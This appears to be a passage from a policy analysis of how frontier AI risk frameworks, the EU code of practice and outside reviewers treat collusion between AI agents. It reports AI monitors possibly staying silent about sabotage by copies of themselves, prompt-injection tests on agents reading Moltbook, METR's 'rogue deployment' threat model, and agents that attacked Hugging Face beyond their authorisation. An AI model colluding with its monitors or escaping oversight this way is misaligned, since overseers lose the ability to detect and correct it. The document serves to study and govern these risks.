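The next edition of the lab's report, version 1.5, is dated 15 February 2026 and is also titled *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Liu and colleagues present it as an update on five risk areas, which they cover in detail. It has no section on collusion or on biological and chemical risks, although both remain in the overall list of risks. Liu and colleagues give no reason for omitting them in the introduction, conclusions or change log.

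The lab does not seem to have abandoned the subject, since its project page, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, describes version 1.5 as an incremental update and still lists "Multi-agent fraud" as the seventh area of evaluation. But the published collusion results cover only models available by July 2025, not the 13 newer models added in the February edition, which include GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Z.ai's GLM-4.7. The gap is significant because the lab warned in July that newly released models were getting gradually worse scores on collusion.

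Two other parts of the February edition concern agents that influence one another. In one, Liu and colleagues tested how well ten new models could change another model's opinion through dialogue. They also trained two Qwen models to resist manipulation, which reduced the average shift in their opinions by 62% and 49% without harming their general abilities. The July report already covered models persuading models, so this work did not replace the collusion test. It also addresses a different problem, since the ten fraudsters in the collusion test shared a goal from the start and did not need to persuade one another.

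The other part was new and concerned Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had opened on 28 January 2026, less than three weeks before the edition appeared. Many of its members run on OpenClaw, open-source software for personal assistants that can rewrite the files describing their own character and behaviour. Liu and colleagues tested whether agents that changed themselves after reading Moltbook posts became easier to hijack with malicious instructions planted in what they read. The attacks instead became less successful, with their success rate falling by between 3.33% and 20%, depending on the model.

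The likely reason is that the agents had been reading about security, since about 38% of the top posts and 25% of a sample of posts dealt with safety or attacks. On a forum with different content, the influence of other agents' posts could make agents less safe. Liu and colleagues tested only a few open models and tracked changes to only one kind of file, while OpenClaw agents store information in six formats. The study is good evidence that agents can pick up behaviour from one another without anyone intending it, but it provides no evidence about whether they would cooperate against their users.

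### Z.ai's framework for open-weight models

In November 2026, Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, published a framework with Concordia AI for *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download. It accompanies version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework, from July 2026. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) discuss misuse and accidents but deliberately leave out systemic risks and loss of control. They see no substantial evidence that releasing a model's weights makes these risks worse, and say they will add them if such evidence appears.

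The main text contains no form of "multi-agent", "subagent", "swarm" or "collude". The red lines that Tse and colleagues list from version 2.0 concern cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale persuasion and loss of control, but not collusion.

In the experiment that Hammond and colleagues cite, Claude 3 Opus produced vulnerable code together with a copy of Llama 2 stripped of its safeguards. This is some evidence that open release makes a difference, because Llama 2 is an open-weight model, and an attacker can remove the safeguards from such a model much more easily than from one that runs only on its developer's servers. DeepSeek-R1's success at fraud is weaker evidence. R1 is also open-weight, but the lab tested it unmodified, so its behaviour may reflect DeepSeek's safety training more than the form of release.

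Tse and colleagues could reply that both cases are misuse, which they do cover. They recommend that developers find out, before release, the most dangerous things a well-resourced attacker could get a model to do. Their list of modifications to test includes further training, editing a model's parameters and merging it with another model. It omits running the model alongside a different one, which would be easier for an attacker than most items on the list.

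They come closest to discussing a multi-agent risk in a passage on shared flaws. If many applications rely on a few open models, one unresolved flaw can cause correlated and cascading failures, and the original developer cannot make anyone install a fix. They propose no specific test for this risk.

Open release also removes several of the tools that other developers use against groups of agents. OpenAI can monitor agents on its own systems and is building a way to halt whole groups of them at once. Z.ai can do neither once people run GLM on their own computers, so it has to do nearly all its multi-agent testing before it publishes the weights. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai first let vetted security partners evaluate the model, then widened access through its own service, and published the weights last. In staged releases like this, it could test teams of agents during the first two stages, when it can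 still withdraw the model.

The framework does not commit Z.ai to act on the results, because it makes recommendations to developers in general, not promises about Z.ai's own models. As Zhipu.ai, the company had signed the Seoul commitments, which set a February 2025 deadline for publishing a framework. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with frameworks, and Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not among them. For DeepSeek and Alibaba, the Shanghai tests do provide some public evidence of how groups of their agents behave.

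### Seven other developers

METR's count included seven companies besides the five with the best-known frontier models. Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA and the coding-model start-up Magic are American, Cohere is Canadian, G42 is Emirati and Naver is South Korean. The table lists the main risks that METR identified in each company's framework, along with three elements that affect whether a finding about a team of agents could change a decision.

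| Developer and framework | Main risks | Capability thresholds | Commitment to draw out a model's full abilities in tests | Conditions for halting deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy, including AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework | The same kinds of weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
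| G42, Frontier AI Safety Framework | Biological threats; cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Magic, AGI Readiness Policy | Cyberattacks; AI research; autonomous replication; biological weapons | Yes | No | No |
| Naver, AI Safety Framework | Loss of control; misuse | No | No | Yes |
| NVIDIA, Frontier AI Risk Assessment | Cyberattacks; the same kinds of weapons as Microsoft; persuasion; large-scale unlawful discrimination | No | No | No |
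| Cohere, Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | Malicious use; harmful outputs | No | No | No |

None of these main risks is specifically about interaction between agents, which suggests that none of the seven companies had made it a category of its own by the end of 2025. A finding about a group of agents would therefore have to count under another heading. The frameworks may still mention such interaction, since METR compared the main risks and not every passage.

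The frameworks of Microsoft, Amazon and G42 have the most room for tests of interacting agents, because they combine thresholds with a commitment to tests that do not underestimate what a model can do. If a team of agents could carry out a cyberattack that one agent could not, a test limited to one agent would break that commitment. The same reasoning applies to Microsoft's advanced autonomy category, in which it rates a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical.

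These thresholds would not clearly cover a tendency, such as copies of a model concealing one another's mistakes. Naver's loss-of-control category seems to fit such a finding better, but METR found no capability thresholds in Naver's framework. Magic could treat a population of copies as part of autonomous replication. Its framework has conditions for halting development but not deployment, and Cohere's has conditions for neither. METR notes that Cohere and NVIDIA both emphasise risks in particular fields of use rather than focusing only on catastrophes. That approach could suit the more ordinary harms caused by groups of agents, such as price-fixing, which OpenAI's and Meta's criteria largely exclude.

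## What the European code of practice and outside reviewers ask developers to report

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists collusion between AI systems as a possible source of severe risk. Developers who sign the code have to consider collusion but don't always have to test for it. Outside reviewers have mostly paid less attention to the subject. Among them, METR gave it the most attention in early 2026, when it assessed the agents working inside four companies.

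### Collusion in the European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*. These are risks specific to such models that could affect the EU market or society on a large scale. (Shanghai AI Laboratory uses the same term for risks that depend on society as well as on the model.) The European Commission released the code in July 2025 as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply. Companies that don't sign must do so by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

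The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out developers' duties, and five of its passages directly concern interaction between AI systems.

| Where it appears | Wording | Force |
|---|---|---|
| List of model propensities | "'colluding' with other AI models/systems" | Potential source of risk to consider |
| List of model propensities | "mis-coordination or conflict with other AI models/systems" | Potential source of risk to consider |
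| List of affordances and other sources | "interactions with other AI models and/or AI systems" | Potential source of risk to consider |
| List of affordances and other sources | "access to tools (including other AI models/systems)" | Potential source of risk to consider |
| Examples of safety mitigations | "techniques to enable safe ecosystems of AI agents" | Optional |

The two propensities cover all three failures that Hammond and colleagues had described earlier that year: miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

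### When a signatory has to test for it

A signatory first lists the risks its model could pose to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. It then analyses the nature and sources of each risk and decides which ones are systemic. It considers collusion at this second step, as a possible source of risk.

Suppose a company uses copies of its model to monitor its coding agents, and lists undetected sabotage of safety research as a possible risk. When it looks for causes, the code's list should lead it to consider whether the monitors might collude with the agents. The company has to analyse the risk further only if it decides that the risk is systemic. It must then test the model, work out how the harm could happen, estimate its probability and severity, and judge whether the risk is acceptable.

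Signatories must always assess four risks, regardless of this selection: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Collusion with monitors fits best under loss of control, which Samwald and colleagues define as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down "a model". The possible causes they name include deception and power-seeking, but not collusion.

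The provision on testing safeguards probably matters more. The more a signatory's case for safety depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the signatory has to test it, including whether anything has "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted" it. A company that relies heavily on AI monitors would struggle to comply without checking whether the monitors report misbehavior by copies of themselves. A company that relied on sealed environments instead would have a much weaker duty to check this.

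The code also allows but does not require a fixed limit on collusion. For each of the four compulsory risks, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on capabilities, and it may also take propensities into account. For example, it could place a model in a higher tier if the model's copies conceal more than 1% of known sabotage. A signatory may proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, so a finding about collusion could stop a release, but the company sets the limit itself.

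### Price-fixing and shared advice

The code leaves more room for economic harms than OpenAI's five criteria do. Under the code, a risk can be systemic without being new, sudden or irreversible, although speed and irreversibility count towards that judgement. The code also lists economic security among the examples that signatories should draw on.

This would help with the danger OpenAI described in 2023, that many banks might act on the same model's advice. A crash caused this way could plausibly qualify as systemic even if banks had relied on similar software before. Price-fixing is a harder case because a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Much simpler algorithms can already raise prices, so a developer could reasonably argue that its model adds little to the danger, unless its agents can form cartels that simpler software could not.

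### Duties that reach teams of agents

Several general duties in the code could reveal more about interacting agents than the passages that mention such agents. The safety chapter applies to developers of models, not of complete AI systems, but signatories should consider the systems people will foreseeably build with a model. Their tests must match the model's expected use, for example by using equivalent scaffolding, which is more specific than Google DeepMind's promise of "appropriate scaffolding". If a company plans to sell a coding service with an orchestrator and subagents, testing one agent alone would not meet the code's standard.

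Before they put a model on the market, signatories also send the EU's AI Office a Model Report that describes how the model is used, including in the "development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". The AI Office should therefore learn when a company uses a model to supervise other models, which anyone assessing the risk of collusion would need to know first.

The report must also include at least five random samples from each relevant test, which is very few. If a monitor wrongly stays silent in 3% of trials, the chance that five samples include even one such case is

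1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.14, or 14%.

The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, and it would need one to study rare behaviour.

Signatories must also update the Model Report for an unchanged model if they have reason to think that their case for safety no longer holds, for example because of a material change in how AI systems use the model. A much better orchestrator for existing agents could be such a change, so the code partly fills a gap in Google DeepMind's framework.

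A signatory must send an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. The report must cover the chain of events as far as the company knows it. In an attack like the one on Hugging Face, the agents' message board would belong in that report if the company knew about it. About two weeks after it disclosed the attack, OpenAI first told the public that its agents had communicated.

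The public may see little of what developers report under the code. Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information.

### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Seven of the twelve companies that METR counted as having frameworks have signed either the whole code or its safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that Meta had already announced it would not sign.

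Signing the code matters somewhat, because the European Commission focuses its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow it. But companies that neither have nor plan a model with systemic risk can sign without the safety chapter, so the list of signatories overstates how many developers have accepted that chapter's duties.

The code's wording has had little visible effect on the signatories' own frameworks. The closest match is OpenAI's phrase "colluding with oversight models", which OpenAI published three months before the code. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework and version 3.4 of Anthropic's came after the code, and neither mentions collusion, although Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report does.

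These omissions don't show that either company has broken the code, because a framework needs only a high-level description of how the company manages risk, and the analysis of particular risks belongs in the Model Reports. It is also hard to tell from the list of signatories which companies test teams of agents. Meta, which didn't sign, published one of the better team tests.

### California's threshold for a model

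California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to describe the thresholds they use to judge whether "a frontier model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", as METR quotes it. This wording focuses on the capabilities of one model, but it can also cover a team of copies, since a developer can ask what damage its model could do when run as a hundred cooperating agents.

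Capability thresholds are poorly suited to propensities, such as a model's tendency to protect its copies, and to cases where models from different companies are dangerous only in combination. The developer chooses the thresholds, so it can satisfy this provision without setting one for interaction between agents.

### What reviewers compare

METR identified nine elements that frameworks have in common, such as capability thresholds, conditions for halting development and outside accountability. These elements are procedural, so it means little that none mentions collusion. The threats METR lists for the twelve frameworks are more informative, and none is specifically about interaction between agents.

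METR was describing existing frameworks, not recommending what they should contain. But a company writing its first framework may well use such a list as a guide, and would then probably repeat the gap.

The Future of Life Institute was better placed to notice the gap, because in 2025 it compared five companies' frameworks with the European code. Its comparison summarised the code's procedure for identifying risks, including the instruction to consider propensities, but didn't mention agents or collusion.

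The comparison still helps to judge how developers might later add a multi-agent risk to their frameworks. It found that Meta held workshops with experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes and then designed tests for them. Google DeepMind promised to keep assessing whether other areas posed severe risks. OpenAI and Anthropic had programmes for adversarial testing and for rewarding people who found flaws, while xAI had no process specifically for unknown risks. Meta's workshops look the most promising for identifying multi-agent risks, because someone usually has to imagine how agents might interact before anyone can design a test, and ordinary adversarial testing tends to focus on the current product.

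In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. No indicator's title refers to interacting agents. The closest is "Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions", in the section on existential safety, where no company scored above a D+.

The seven experts on the panel could weight the evidence as they wished, so a good test of collusion might have raised a company's grade, but a company choosing which tests to run would have had little reason to expect that. By contrast, signing the European code is a separate indicator.

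The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, about five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so the grades do not reflect it. But its recommendation that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment "before broad internal use rather than after" proved timely.

### Assessing a company instead of a model

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* uses the company as its unit of analysis. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning. They also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast that AI was progressing.

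Assessing the whole company can reveal risks that a system card would miss. Suppose a company uses one model to write code and an older one to monitor it. Each model's card may report good results without covering the risk that the older model fails to detect sabotage by the newer one. An assessor can ask which models work together, what access they have and who would notice a problem. The assessor can also examine models that the company never intends to release, like the prototype that did most of the damage in July.

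METR asked whether internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", which it defined as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". The definition counts a group of agents as a single threat, whether they are copies of one model or not. METR then considered three questions:

- Means: what harmful actions could the agents take?
- Motive: might they attempt such actions?
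- Opportunity: could an attempt succeed despite the company's safeguards?

Collusion would matter most for the third question. An agent with modest abilities has a much better opportunity if its monitor stays silent.

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected how robust such deployments could plausibly be to increase substantially within months. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face four months after the assessment ended. The attack supports METR's concern but is an imperfect test of its prediction, because OpenAI had started the agents itself for an authorised test, and they then did things nobody had permitted.

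METR's conclusion is about agents used inside the four companies. It may not apply to agents that customers run, which have different permissions and monitoring.

The companies also had considerable influence over what became public. Any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its private information, and each could redact or anonymise what it had shared. METR acknowledges that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither firmly supported nor important to its conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so readers can't tell from the report whose monitoring is weakest.

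However, none of the four could veto the whole report, whereas Anthropic could veto METR's later review of its August Risk Report. METR tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026. Regular assessments would be especially useful for groups of agents, whose abilities may change when a company gives them a new tool or runs more of them.

### How experts rate multi-agent risk

Whether reviewers should give interacting agents more attention depends partly on how dangerous they are compared with other risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* provides some evidence from a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's answers and reasons, and can revise their own. The 272 experts considered 24 risks between September and November 2025. The multi-agent category covered conflict, collusion, cascading failures, new security weaknesses,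 and a lack of shared information and trust.

Experts rated the severity only of risks they knew about, and 109 of them claimed expertise in multi-agent risks. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Someone who gave the five levels 5, 15, 30, 30 and 20 points would have an average severity of

0.05 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.20 × 5 = 3.45.

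The experts rated five other risks as more severe than multi-agent risks if companies and governments added no new safeguards: dangerous capabilities (an average of 3.49), competition between developers (3.49), weapons and cyberattacks (3.49), concentration of power (3.47), and false information (3.44). Multi-agent risks were also outside the top five when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most.

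The experts still took multi-agent risks seriously. They gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, even with practical, cost-effective safeguards in place. Multi-agent risks were not among the five that exceeded 10% in that scenario, so their estimate was between 5% and 10%.

These figures describe what specialists believed in late 2025, before the attack on Hugging Face, and they may be too high. Specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. The experts in this study also chose to take part and rated the risks closest to their own work. The ranking is uncertain too, because different groups of experts rated different risks and the top five averages differ by only 0.05 points.

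The ranking is a poor guide to what developers should test because its categories overlap. If experts mostly thought of an attack by hundreds of cooperating agents as a cyberattack, its severity would raise the cyberattack score but not the multi-agent score.
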